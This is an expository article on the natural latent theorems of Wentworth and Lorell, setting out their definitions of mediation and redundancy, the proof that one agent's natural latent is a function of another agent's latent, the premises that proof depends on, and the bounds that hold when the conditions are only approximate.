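# What the natural latent theorems assume about the agents they cover

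## Two agents, one set of observations, different internal variables

A natural latent is, roughly, a variable in a probabilistic model that holds everything two parts of the world have in common and nothing else about either of them. The natural latent theorems, mainly the work of John Wentworth and David Lorell, concern two agents who watch the same world and make the same predictions about it. They give conditions under which one agent's internal variables must be recoverable from the other's. The theorems use ordinary probability and information theory, but wider questions motivate them, such as whether a concept from an old scientific theory will survive in its successor, or whether a human concept has a counterpart inside an AI system.

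The difficulty is an old one in the philosophy of science. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, put forward a thesis of underdetermination. As Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, states it, every scientific theory has a rival that is empirically equivalent to it but logically incompatible with it, and nobody can dismiss the rival as the same theory in other words. Quine left open whether this is true. His thesis belongs with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* lists as contrastive underdetermination, where the same evidence supports several theories equally well. (The holist kind concerns a failed prediction, after which scientists can still choose which of their assumptions to give up.)

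*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) takes up a milder version of Quine's problem, in which two models make identical predictions with very different internal variables but need not contradict each other. It is easy to build probabilistic models like this. Yet in practice concepts seem to converge. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have found most of the candidate meanings before they hear it, and that neural networks appear to contain representations of concepts people recognise. But they found no guarantee of convergence, so they ask when one agent can be sure that her variables are a function of the other agent's, without knowing which variables the other agent uses.

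Most of the theory is in three texts. The post *Natural Latents: The Math* introduced the original definitions in December 2023. The paper by Wentworth and Lorell restated the theory with stricter and simpler definitions in September 2025, and a machine-checked proof connected the two sets of definitions in August 2026.

### What the agents share and where they differ

Wentworth and Lorell call the agents Alice and Bob. Each has a generative model, a probabilistic recipe for producing what the agent sees. The *observables* are the parts of the world that both agents predict. There must be at least two, X1 and X2, and the agents must agree on how to divide what they see into them. People usually picture X1 and X2 as far apart in space or time, though the mathematics does not require it. Alice and Bob may disagree about other things in the world, as long as they agree about the observables.

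A *latent variable*, or latent, usually written Λ, is a variable in an agent's model that the agent does not observe but that helps explain the observables. If the observables are flips of a bent coin, the coin's unknown bias is a latent. In *Natural Latents: The Math*, a latent amounts to a rule that gives the probabilities of the latent's values for each possible value of the observables. For the coin, the rule gives the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible biases after seeing a given set of flips.

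The *predictive distribution* is what remains of a model after one averages out the latents, that is, the probabilities it gives to the observables alone. Suppose Alice thinks a coin is fair, while Bob thinks it has either two heads or two tails and gives each possibility a probability of one half. Over a single flip their predictive distributions are the same, 50 per cent heads. Over two flips they differ, because Bob rules out a head followed by a tail. The theorems start from *agreement on observables*, the premise that the two predictive distributions over X1 and X2 match exactly:

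P(X1 = x1, X2 = x2 | Alice's model) = P(X1 = x1, X2 = x2 | Bob's model), for all x1 and x2.

A small example will serve from here on. Take three fair, independent bits S, A and B, and let X1 = (S, A) and X2 = (S, B). The two observables are two-digit strings with the same first digit, and each has a second digit of its own. Their predictive distribution looks like this:

| | X2 = 00 | X2 = 01 | X2 = 10 | X2 = 11 |
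|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 00 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 01 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Several models produce this table. Alice's model flips a coin for S and then adds a random digit to each string, so her latent is S. Bob's model first draws a whole string (S, A), uses it as X1, and makes X2 by keeping the first digit and drawing a new second one, so his latent is (S, A). A third agent, Carol, has a model that draws X2 first, as (S, B), and makes X1 from it in the same way, so her latent is (S, B). No observation of X1 and X2 could favour one of the three models over the others.

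But Alice's latent can be computed from either Bob's or Carol's by dropping the second digit. Bob's latent can't be computed from Carol's, because Carol's doesn't contain the digit A. Alice's latent is therefore *translatable*, meaning that it is a function of the other agent's latent, whether that agent is Bob or Carol. The theorems are about what makes S translatable.

### Counting in bits

Four quantities from information theory do nearly all the work. The first is *entropy*, H(X), the average number of bits one needs to specify the value of X:

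H(X) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x).

A flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a flip of a two-headed coin has 0 bits, and a flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. In the running example, X1 consists of two fair bits, so H(X1) = 2 bits.

*Conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the average number of bits still needed to specify Y after learning X. Someone who has seen X2 knows S but not A, so H(X1|X2) = 1. When H(Y|X) is zero, Y is a function of X. When it is small but not zero, the July 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* treats Y as approximately a function of X, with an error of H(Y|X) bits.

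*Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other. Here I(X1;X2) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is the shared digit. The conditional version, I(X;Y|Z), is the information X and Y still give about each other once Z is known. It equals zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. The two strings are independent given S, so I(X1;X2|S) = 0.

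The last quantity, *KL divergence*, measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log2 [P(x)/Q(x)].

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Mutual information is the divergence of the true joint distribution from the one the variables would have if they were independent. In the example, the true distribution puts 1/8 on each of eight of the sixteen cells, and the independent one would put 1/16 on each of all sixteen. The ratio is 2 wherever the true probability is positive, so the mutual information is log2 2 = 1 bit, as before.

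KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, however, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. If P is a fair coin and Q a two-headed one, D(Q‖P) is 1 bit, while D(P‖Q) is infinite because Q gives zero probability to tails, which P produces half the time. The divergence between two distributions can also be larger than the sum of the divergences through a third. If coins A, B and C have probabilities of heads of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05, D(A‖B) is about 0.21 bits and D(B‖C) about 0.32, but D(A‖C) is about 1.20.

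### Mediation and redundancy

A latent meets the condition of *mediation* if X1 and X2 are independent given the latent:

P(x1, x2 | λ) = P(x1 | λ) · P(x2 | λ).

Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a mediator. Their example is a die of unknown bias. Early rolls help to predict later ones only through what they reveal about the bias, so someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing more about later rolls from them. *Natural Latents: The Math* compares the latent to a pipe that carries all the information between X1 and X2. The *mediation error*, I(X1;X2|Λ), is the number of bits of dependence between X1 and X2 that remain once the latent is known.

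*Redundancy* runs the other way. A latent meets it if one can work out its value from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone:

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), for some functions f1 and f2.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent like this a redund. They illustrate it with a picture of a bicycle, where you can tell the bicycle's colour from any small patch of the frame. The *redundancy error* is the uncertainty about the latent, in bits, that remains once one observable is known. It is H(Λ|X1) for the first observable and H(Λ|X2) for the second.

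Mediation requires the latent to include whatever X1 and X2 share, and redundancy allows it to include only what both of them reveal. A *natural latent* meets both conditions, exactly or approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two widely separated chunks of a gas at thermal equilibrium, where the natural latent is temperature. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of the two chunks are independent.

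In the running example, S passes both tests. Given S, only A is left unknown in X1 and only B in X2, and these bits are independent, so S mediates. S is also the first digit of both strings, so it is redundant. Bob's latent (S, A) mediates too, because it already contains everything in X1, and seeing X1 again adds nothing about X2. But it is not redundant, since X2 carries no information about A, and H(S, A|X2) is 1 bit. A constant latent that always has the value 7 is perfectly redundant, since anyone can work it out from either string, but it does not mediate, because knowing it leaves the full bit of dependence between X1 and X2 in place.

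Adding information to a mediator can stop it from mediating, although Bob's extra digit does no harm. Suppose the latent is S together with a bit recording whether A and B are equal. Given that latent, X1 determines X2, and the mediation error goes back up to 1 bit. *Natural Latents: The Math* describes the same problem with real dice. The bias is an approximate natural latent over many rolls, but the exact frequencies in those rolls can't replace it, because anyone who has them and every roll but one can work out the last roll exactly.

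### Latents with noise in them

So far redundancy has meant that each observable fixes the latent's value. A latent that satisfies this version, along with mediation, is a *deterministic* natural latent, and it is the kind that the September 2025 paper uses. The original definition of December 2023 was looser. A *stochastic* natural latent must still mediate, but it may remain uncertain after one has seen both observables, so long as the second adds nothing to what the first has revealed about it:

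P(λ | x1, x2) = P(λ | x1) = P(λ | x2).

The redundancy errors accordingly become I(Λ;X2|X1), the number of bits X2 adds about the latent once X1 is known, and I(Λ;X1|X2), the same with X1 and X2 swapped.

A latent that contains noise can be a stochastic natural latent without being a deterministic one. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell note that adding a coin flip independent of the observables to any stochastic natural latent produces another one. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives the example of a latent that combines a coin's bias with the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. In the running example, call the irrelevant flip N. The latent (S, N) is an exact stochastic natural latent, since the strings reveal nothing about N, separately or together. As a deterministic latent, it has an error of 1 bit for each string.

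A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, an August 2025 post, gives a more everyday example. The temperature in a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs and whether the person in front of it has goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, someone who has looked at the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the goose pimples, but still can't tell the temperature to the degree. Temperature is then a stochastic natural latent but a poor deterministic one. The coarser variable "warm enough to fog the mirror, or not" is a deterministic natural latent.

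Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because X2 cannot add more information about Λ than X1 leaves missing (I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ H(Λ|X1)). Whether every stochastic natural latent has a deterministic one nearby is a much harder question when the conditions hold only approximately.

The errors of all five latents, in bits, are these:

| Latent | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy errors, from X1 and from X2 | Stochastic redundancy errors, from X1 and from X2 |
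|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| (S, A) | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| (S, whether A = B) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| (S, N) | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

The September 2025 paper requires each observable alone to determine the latent, whereas the March version required only that dropping any one observable loses no information about the latent. For the bicycle, the September condition means that the colour can be identified from one small patch, and the March condition means that it can be identified from a picture with one pixel hidden. The two conditions differ only when there are more than two observables, because with two, dropping one leaves just the other.

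### When there is nothing to find

These definitions don't guarantee that a natural latent exists, but Wentworth and Lorell work out when an exact one does. Redundancy implies that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with certainty, which is a strict constraint linking the two observables. Mediation adds that the observables must be independent given the shared value. Conversely, any constraint with that property supplies a natural latent. In the running example, the constraint is that the first digits match. It appears in the table as two blocks of equal probabilities with zeros everywhere else, and S is the label of the block.

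Most pairs of variables have no such blocks. Take two flips of one coin that lands heads either nine times in ten or one time in ten, with both kinds of coin equally likely beforehand. The kind of coin mediates perfectly between the flips, but a single flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Using the first flip as the latent is worse, because the second flip leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the first. A constant latent leaves 0.32 bits of dependence between the flips. *Natural Latents: The Math* uses two flips of a coin of unknown bias as its standard example of a system without a good natural latent, and attributes the problem to a shortage of data. If each observable is instead a batch of a thousand flips of this coin, either batch identifies the kind of coin almost with certainty, and the kind of coin becomes a natural latent with hardly any error.

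## The proof of translatability and the premises it uses

The guarantee that a natural latent of Alice's is a function of Bob's latent rests on Theorem 1, which Wentworth and Lorell call "Mediator Determines Redund". If one latent is a mediator and another is a redund over the same observables, the redund is always a function of the mediator. Roughly, information that both observables reveal can only have reached them both through the mediator, so the mediator must contain it.

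### A mediator determines every redund

Let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redund, and suppose one probability distribution covers Λ, Λ′ and the observables. For simplicity, let every variable have finitely many values. By redundancy, there are functions f1 and f2 such that Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. The exact proof then takes four steps.

1. Pick any value λ that the mediator takes with positive probability. Given Λ = λ, X1 and X2 are independent. Since f1(X1) depends only on X1 and f2(X2) only on X2, these two are also independent given λ.
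2. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) are the same variable, Λ′. So, given λ, Λ′ is independent of itself.
3. For any value v, this means that

P(Λ′ = v | λ) = P(f1(X1) = v and f2(X2) = v | λ) = P(f1(X1) = v | λ) · P(f2(X2) = v | λ) = P(Λ′ = v | λ)².

The only numbers that equal their own squares are 0 and 1. The probabilities of all the values of Λ′ given λ add up to 1, so exactly one value, g(λ), has probability 1. This holds for every λ, so Λ′ = g(Λ).

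Wentworth and Lorell give the proof in pictures. They draw mediation as a diagram with arrows from Λ to X1 and X2. Because X1 and X2 each fix Λ′, they can attach a copy of Λ′ to each and the diagram stays true, by a rule they call the Dangly Bit Lemma. Then they erase X1 and X2. This leaves Λ with two copies of Λ′ attached to it, which means that the copies are independent given Λ. Two copies of one variable can only be independent given Λ if Λ fixes their value. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* contained this short proof in July 2024. The advantage of the pictures is that each step adds a known amount of error, in bits, when the conditions hold only approximately.

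In the running example, (S, A) can serve as the mediator and S as the redund. If the mediator is (1, 0), then X1 is 10 and X2 is either 10 or 11. Both strings begin with 1, so g(1, 0) = 1. If a constant replaces (S, A), the proof fails at the first step. The first digits of X1 and X2 are always equal, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so they are not independent given the constant.

In 2023, Wentworth and Lorell illustrated the scope of the result with two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Either chunk reveals whether the temperature is above 50°C, so that fact is a redund, at least to a very good approximation. Pressure and temperature together are a mediator, and the fact can obviously be computed from them. The result also applies to much less convenient mediators, such as the whole microscopic history of the gas between the two chunks, so the fact must be recoverable from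 that history too.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so Theorem 1 applies to it in both roles. As a redund, it is a function of every mediator. Wentworth and Lorell call this *minimality*, because every other mediator contains at least as much information. As a mediator, it determines every redund, which they call *maximality*. In the running example, the mediators include S, (S, A), (S, B) and the full pair (X1, X2), each of which contains S. The only redunds are S, relabelled versions of S, and constants.

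If two latents are both natural, each is a function of the other. They are then *isomorphic*, meaning that they sort the possible observations into the same groups and differ at most in the groups' labels. For example, one agent may record the shared digit as 0 or 1 and another as "even" or "odd", and a two-line dictionary translates between them.

Exact isomorphism depends on the deterministic definition, because the stochastic natural latent (S, N), which includes the irrelevant coin flip, can't be computed from S. In March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell could conclude only that two stochastic natural latents hold the same information about the observables.

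### Guaranteed translation, in both directions

Theorem 2 introduces two agents, Alice and Bob. It assumes that they agree on the observables and that each agent's latent mediates between X1 and X2 in that agent's own model. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent ΛA is a function of Bob's latent ΛB, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if ΛA is a natural latent. Here ΛB means all the latent variables in Bob's model taken together.

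In the "if" half, Alice's latent is a redund and Bob's is a mediator, but they belong to different models, so the proof first finds a redund in Bob's model. In Alice's model, ΛA = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. The second equality involves only observables, and Bob gives the observables the same probabilities as Alice, so f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1 in Bob's model too. f1(X1) is therefore a redund in Bob's model, even if Bob has never considered it. Applying Theorem 1 within that model gives f1(X1) = g(ΛB).

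Alice doesn't need to know anything about ΛB for this. But the function g varies from one Bob to another, so she can be sure in advance only that some function exists.

For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use X1 itself as his latent. X1 mediates between X1 and X2 because, once its value is given, it can no longer vary with X2. This choice doesn't restrict what Bob can predict, since he can draw X1 with the agreed probabilities and then draw X2 from the agreed probabilities given X1. He could equally well start from X2. Bob and Carol do this in the running example, where their latents (S, A) and (S, B) are X1 and X2 under other names.

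For Alice's latent to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X1 alone and of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem already assumes that her latent mediates, so meeting this condition as well makes it natural.

This half of the theorem depends entirely on the words "whichever mediator Bob uses". Alice's latent has to be translatable for every possible Bob, including one who uses a raw observation to explain everything else. If she knew more about him, a weaker condition could be enough. Suppose X1 comes before X2 in time, and every agent Alice might meet keeps the full record of X1 and predicts X2 from it. Then the latent (S, A) is translatable to all of them even though it isn't natural, because the class contains no agent of Carol's type, for whom the translation would fail. The theorem therefore shows that translatable concepts must be natural latents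 when the translation has to work for an unrestricted class of agents. Real learners with similar training or similar limits could well form a much narrower class, for which the theorem doesn't establish this.

The unrestricted guarantee is not possible when no natural latent exists. This happens with two flips of the coin that lands heads either nine times in ten or one time in ten. All four outcomes are possible, so only a constant can be a function of each flip separately, and a constant does not mediate between the flips. The constant is the largest redund, but there is no smallest mediator.

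### Why Alice's latent has to mediate

The assumption that Alice's latent mediates can't be derived from the guarantee. A constant latent is a function of anything Bob could use, so it satisfies the guarantee perfectly without mediating.

Neither half of the proof uses the assumption that ΛA mediates. The first half needs only that ΛA is a redund, and the second half derives only that it is one. Without the assumption, it is still true that every mediator determines a latent if and only if the latent is a redund, but this includes trivial redunds. If the strings shared two digits instead of one, the first shared digit alone would be translatable but would miss half of what the strings have in common. Assuming that ΛA mediates ensures that Alice is translating everything the observables share. The proofs of maximality and isomorphism do use this assumption.

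### With three or more observables

The "only if" half depends on there being just two observables. With three, X1 alone is generally not a mediator, because X2 and X3 may still depend on each other given X1. The March 2025 version of the theorem allows any number of observables, so Wentworth and Lorell let Bob use all but one of them. Those remaining observables always mediate. The argument then yields only the March form of redundancy, in which any single observable can be left out.

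For example, suppose S, T, A and B are independent fair bits and the three observables are (S, A), (S, T) and (T, B). The latent (S, T) mediates, and any two observables determine it, but (S, A) alone does not determine T. Every mediator over the three observables still determines (S, T). So for three or more observables, the September 2025 condition that each observable must determine the latent is sufficient for translation but stronger than necessary. The September 2025 theorem avoids this problem because it concerns some pair of observables.

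With only one observable, the proof gives no guarantee. Any variable, even a constant, mediates over a single observable, and there is no second copy of Λ′ to compare with the first.

### The premises and where each one enters

The premises of Theorem 2, together with the redundancy of Alice's latent, are as follows.

| Premise | Where the proof uses it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
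| Each agent has a joint distribution over X1, X2 and the agent's latent | Throughout: both conditions are statements about this distribution | "Independent given the latent" has no meaning |
| The agents agree exactly on the observables | To carry f1(X1) = f2(X2) from Alice's model into Bob's | Bob may think all four digits are independent, and then he needs no latent |
| The agents divide the observables in the same way | To bring Alice's redundancy and Bob's mediation to bear on the same X1 and X2 | Bob may put both copies of S in one part |
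| Bob's latent mediates | In step 1 of Theorem 1 | Bob's latent may leave out what the observables share |
| Alice's latent is a redund | In step 2 of Theorem 1 | Alice may use (S, A), and Carol's latent has no A |
| Alice's latent mediates | Not in the translation itself, but in calling the latent natural | A constant qualifies |

Redundancy is the only condition that applies to Alice's latent but not to Bob's. Bob's latent can contain any amount of extra information, provided it mediates. For example, it can include every digit of X1 and still contain S.

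The theorem needs a joint distribution, which rules out some systems. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs assigns no probabilities to the pictures, so it has no predictive distribution to agree with. A program that predicts X2 from X1 gives only the distribution of X2 conditional on X1, so someone has to supply the probabilities of X1.

### How much agreement the exact proof uses

The exact argument for sufficiency does not need the full premise of agreement. It only requires that f1(X1) and f2(X2), which never differ in Alice's model, never differ in Bob's either. This holds as long as Bob assigns zero probability to every pair of observations that Alice considers impossible. For example, suppose Bob thinks the shared digit is 1 with probability 2/3, while Alice thinks the probability is 1/2. They disagree about the observables, but the same four steps show that any mediator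 in Bob's model still determines S.

This leeway is of limited use. If an agent allows even a tiny chance that the first digits differ, his model no longer has a redund and the exact proof does not apply. When the conditions hold only approximately, agents with nearly equal predictions can have very different latents, so a tiny disagreement can do more than tiny harm.

The other direction of the theorem uses agreement differently, to determine which possible Bobs Alice must consider. Agreement doesn't exclude the Bob who uses X1 as his latent or the one who uses X2.

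### A Bob who explains nothing

Mediation is the only condition on the internal structure of Bob's model. A Bob whose model doesn't satisfy it might store the table of sixteen probabilities from the running example and draw both strings from it at once. His predictions would be exactly as good as Alice's, but he would have no latent variables, or at most a constant one, and S is not a function of a constant. The zeros in his table show that the first digits always match, but no internal variable accounts for the match.

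Wentworth and Lorell justify the condition by saying that someone building a generative model would typically aim to fully explain the interactions between observables. This is a reasonable description of good modelling practice, but it doesn't show that a learner rewarded only for good predictions will end up with a latent that explains those interactions fully. The theorem doesn't cover a learner without one.

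### Regrouping the same bits

The shared division into X1 and X2 seems harmless, because two agents who agree about everything they see might be expected to agree about its parts. In the running example one can watch the premise fail with nothing else changed. Write the four observed digits separately, as S copy 1, A, S copy 2 and B. Alice divides them in the usual way:

X1 = (S copy 1, A), X2 = (S copy 2, B).

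Bob sees the same four digits and gives every combination the same probability as Alice does, but he groups them differently:

Y1 = (S copy 1, S copy 2), Y2 = (A, B).

Because Y1 and Y2 are independent, a constant mediates between them. Only constants can be functions of both, so the constant is also the natural latent for Bob's division. His model draws Y1 as either 00 or 11 and Y2 as any two digits, without using a latent. Alice's latent S and Bob's constant are perfect natural latents for their respective divisions, but S is not a function of the constant.

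Bob can still read S from the data, since it is the first digit of Y1, but he has no latent that contains it. For him, the match between the two copies is a feature of one observable, so nothing outside that observable is needed to explain it.

There are seven ways to divide the four digits into two non-empty groups. Four of them put the copies of S in different groups, which makes S the natural latent. The other three keep the copies together, so the only natural latent is a constant. So the agents don't have to divide the digits exactly as Alice does, but their divisions must separate the same pieces of shared information.

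Wentworth and Lorell call this premise crucial and say that the agents must "agree (or converge)" on a division. The proof assumes that the agents have already done so, and Wentworth and Lorell give no rule for finding a division. A reviewer of their 2023 post also found it unclear how to pick out the X variables from a general stream of data, but thought this acceptable for the time being. The problem may be easier in practice than in principle. When people picture X1 and X2 as two distant places, or as an earlier and a later time, the division follows their separation in space or time, and agents with similar senses may well divide the data the same way. But then some of the agreement between the agents' concepts comes from their agreement about the parts, which the theorem assumes.

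Regrouping the observables can also improve the proven guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell treat a thousand rolls of a biased die as two observables of five hundred rolls each, because their error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows. The bias is a natural latent under either grouping, but the guarantee is much better with two observables than with a thousand.

### What the proof never uses

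Wentworth and Lorell introduce Alice and Bob as Bayesian agents who have each learned a model. The proof compares only the finished models, so each agent could have arrived at its model by Bayes' rule, gradient descent or chance. The agents also don't need to have goals or act rationally. They can run on different hardware, and they can start with different prior beliefs as long as they end up with the same probabilities for X1 and X2.

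In the exact case, the same g still works after both agents make a Bayesian update on part of the data. If S = g(ΛB) with probability 1 before the update, the equation still holds with probability 1 after they condition on anything they thought possible.

The proof doesn't require the agents' predictions to be true. In 2023 Wentworth and Lorell described the variables as having true frequencies in the world, which different agents model with different latents. This would explain why the agents agree, but the proof assumes the agreement, whatever its source. If the first digits of the real strings were unrelated, Alice and Bob would both be wrong, yet in Bob's model S would still be a function of his latent. The guarantee would be of little use to them, though, because Alice would get two conflicting readings of her own latent whenever X1 began with 0 and X2 with 1.

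Mediation is likewise a property of each agent's model, not of the world. Two chunks of a real gas may be slightly correlated even at a given temperature, but if neither agent's model includes that correlation, both can use temperature as an exact mediator. The theorem concerns variables in the agents' models, so concluding that these correspond to something physical requires separate evidence that the models are good.

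The 2023 version also covers cases with additional variables, such as the rest of the gas around the two chunks. The conclusion still holds if the mediator makes X1 and X2 independent and the additional variables give no information about the redund beyond what either chunk gives. A deterministic redund always meets the second condition, because each chunk alone fully determines it.

### Putting both latents in one distribution

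The question as first stated has a gap. Alice's model contains X1, X2 and ΛA, and Bob's contains X1, X2 and ΛB. Neither model contains both latents, so it isn't obvious what it means for one latent to be a function of the other.

When the latents are deterministic, ΛA is f1(X1), so anyone whose model includes X1 can compute ΛA, and its relation to ΛB follows. The stochastic versions of December 2023 and March 2025 need an extra step. In the March version, Wentworth and Lorell have Bob define a copy of Alice's latent in his own model, using her probabilities for ΛA given X, where X stands for X1 and X2 together. This fixes the joint distribution of ΛA and X, and Bob's model already fixes that of ΛB and X. The joint distribution of the two latents given X is still undetermined.

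The leftover freedom can make the theorem fail. One case that worried Wentworth and Lorell in 2023 was where a bit of one latent is the exclusive or of a random bit in the other latent and a bit of X. (The exclusive or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.) We can construct such a case from the running example. Let N be a fair coin flip independent of the strings, and let Bob's latent be (S, N). Let M be the exclusive or of N and A, and let Alice's latent be (S, M).

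Taken separately, each latent meets the condition required of it. Because N is a fair coin flip independent of the strings, M is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the strings are. To Alice, M is an irrelevant coin flip, and (S, M) is an exact stochastic natural latent. Bob's latent is a mediator. But anyone who has both N and M can work out A. Given Bob's latent, Alice's therefore reveals a full bit about X1 that Bob's doesn't contain, so the hoped-for conclusion, that Bob's latent holds all of Alice's information about the strings, is false.

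The 2023 theorem excludes this with a third condition, which the March paper calls *independent latents*. It requires that ΛA and ΛB be independent given X, so that the agents' latents are related only through the observables:

P(x, λA, λB) = P(x) · P(λA | x, Alice's model) · P(λB | x, Bob's model).

The example violates the condition because anyone who knows the strings also knows A, and so can compute M from N. When the condition holds, Bob's latent contains everything that Alice's reveals about X. One can then generate Alice's latent from Bob's and fresh noise, which is a weaker result than computing it from Bob's alone.

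Alice can always make the third condition true by *resampling*. She takes the observed values of X and draws a new value of ΛA from the probabilities her model gives it for those values, using random bits that nobody else has. The new latent has the same joint distribution with X as the old one, so it is still natural, and it is related to Bob's latent only through X. In the example, she replaces M with a new coin flip, and N and the new flip together reveal nothing about A.

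After resampling, however, the guarantee applies to the new latent, not the one Alice started with. For a die, Wentworth and Lorell explain, the resampled latent is a bias drawn from the biases that the rolls leave plausible, according to their probabilities under Alice's model. For the gas, it is the pressure and temperature as one would estimate them from the two chunks alone.

The third condition is also an assumption about how the agents are connected. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical models of the two flips of the coin that lands heads nine times in ten or one time in ten, and each uses the kind of coin as the latent. If their latents are independent given the flips, they differ about 11 per cent of the time, even though Alice and Bob have the same concept. This happens because the two flips often don't settle which kind of coin it is, and the condition treats each agent's latent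 as a separate draw from the remaining possibilities. If both latents refer to the one actual coin, they always match, and the condition is false.

A deterministic latent has no leftover randomness to correlate with anything, so it meets the third condition automatically. The March paper noted this special case and added that a latent with only a little uncertainty left given X is enough for the approximate version. By September, determinism was part of the definition and the theorem no longer included the third condition. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* acknowledged that this change gave up the resampling construction, because a latent redrawn with fresh random bits is generally not a function of X. The theorem then covers a noisy latent, such as the exact temperature of the bathroom with the foggy mirror, only if some deterministic latent can replace it.

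## How errors in the two conditions pass through the proof

Real observables rarely share anything exactly. Suppose that in the running example the copy of S in the second string is wrong one time in a hundred. Alice and Bob both know this, so their predictions still match, but now every pair of strings is possible. Only a constant can then be computed from each string separately, so the exact proof gives Alice nothing useful. But the first digit of the first string can still be inferred correctly from the second string 99 times in 100, and the translation still nearly holds. When the agents' predictions match exactly and only mediation and redundancy are approximate, the error in the conclusion is at most the sum of the errors in the two conditions.

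### The bound

Let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redund, as before. The approximate form of Theorem 1 is

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

The left side is the number of bits about the redund that someone who knows the mediator still lacks. The right side contains the mediation error of Λ and the two redundancy errors of Λ′. If all three errors are zero, the result reduces to the exact theorem.

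Wentworth and Lorell bound H(Λ′|Λ) by adding up the errors in their diagrammatic proof. The first diagram's error is the mediation error, each attached copy of Λ′ adds at most the redundancy error for its observable, and erasing X1 and X2 adds no error. The final diagram's error is exactly H(Λ′|Λ).

The same bound follows from ordinary entropy algebra, without any diagrams.

1. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ into what X1 would clear up and what it would not: H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1).
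2. The second part is at most H(Λ′|X1), because knowing Λ as well can't increase the average uncertainty.
3. The first part is at most I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ), since adding X2 can't reduce the information. By the chain rule this equals I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2), and its last term is at most H(Λ′|X2).

The mathematics here is already known. *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality* (2025) lists among its standard tools an inequality that gives the bound after applying step 2 once more. A post called *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* also proves the theorem by entropy algebra. According to the post, the argument works almost unchanged if entropy is replaced with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. This version may suit readers who doubt that a probability distribution over two agents'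 latents means anything.

In the example with the faulty copy, let Alice's latent be the first digit of X1. Its redundancy error is 0 from X1 and about 0.08 bits from X2, so any exact mediator Bob uses determines it to within about 0.08 bits. If Bob's latent is X2 itself, the uncertainty left about Alice's latent equals this bound, so no smaller bound would hold here.

Luckily, the errors merely add up. Kenig (2025), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, studied what rules for deriving one independence from others guarantee when their premises hold only approximately. Some guarantee nothing, including one for the case where Y adds nothing about X to someone who knows W, and W adds nothing about X to someone who knows Y. If every combination of values has positive probability, it follows that Y and W together reveal nothing about X. But if X is a fair bit, and Y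 and W are copies of it that are each wrong one time in a thousand, then either copy adds at most about 0.01 bits to the other, while together they reveal almost the whole bit. For independences read off a directed graph, however, Kenig proved that the error never exceeds the sum of the errors in the independences used to build the graph.

The two faulty copies also show why approximate natural latents can exist where exact ones can't. Wentworth and Lorell noted in 2023 that if no combination of observations has probability zero, an exact natural latent exists only when the observables are independent, and it is then trivial. Any pair of values of Y and W can occur, and the two are strongly dependent, so they have no exact natural latent. X is still an excellent approximate one.

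### Which agent answers for which error

In Theorem 2 the redund is Alice's latent and the mediator is Bob's, so the bound becomes

H(ΛA|ΛB) ≤ I(X1;X2|ΛB) + H(ΛA|X1) + H(ΛA|X2).

The first term belongs to Bob and the other two to Alice. She can calculate hers from her own model, but she can't calculate his without knowing his latent. She can therefore only be sure that if Bob's mediation error is below a given bound, his latent determines hers to within a corresponding bound. Her own mediation error isn't part of this bound and matters only when someone wants to recover a redund of Bob's from Alice's latent.

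If Bob's latent is a constant, it explains nothing, and in the original running example his mediation error is 1 bit. The bound then allows 1 bit of uncertainty about S. Since S contains only 1 bit of information, the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

Each term on the right involves the observables and only one of the latents, so the bound holds however the two latents are related given the observables. The September 2025 theorem therefore does not need the condition of independent latents. The bound also holds in the exclusive-or example. Alice's latent there, (S, M), has a redundancy error of 1 bit for each string, so the bound allows up to 2 bits of failure, and the actual failure is 1 bit.

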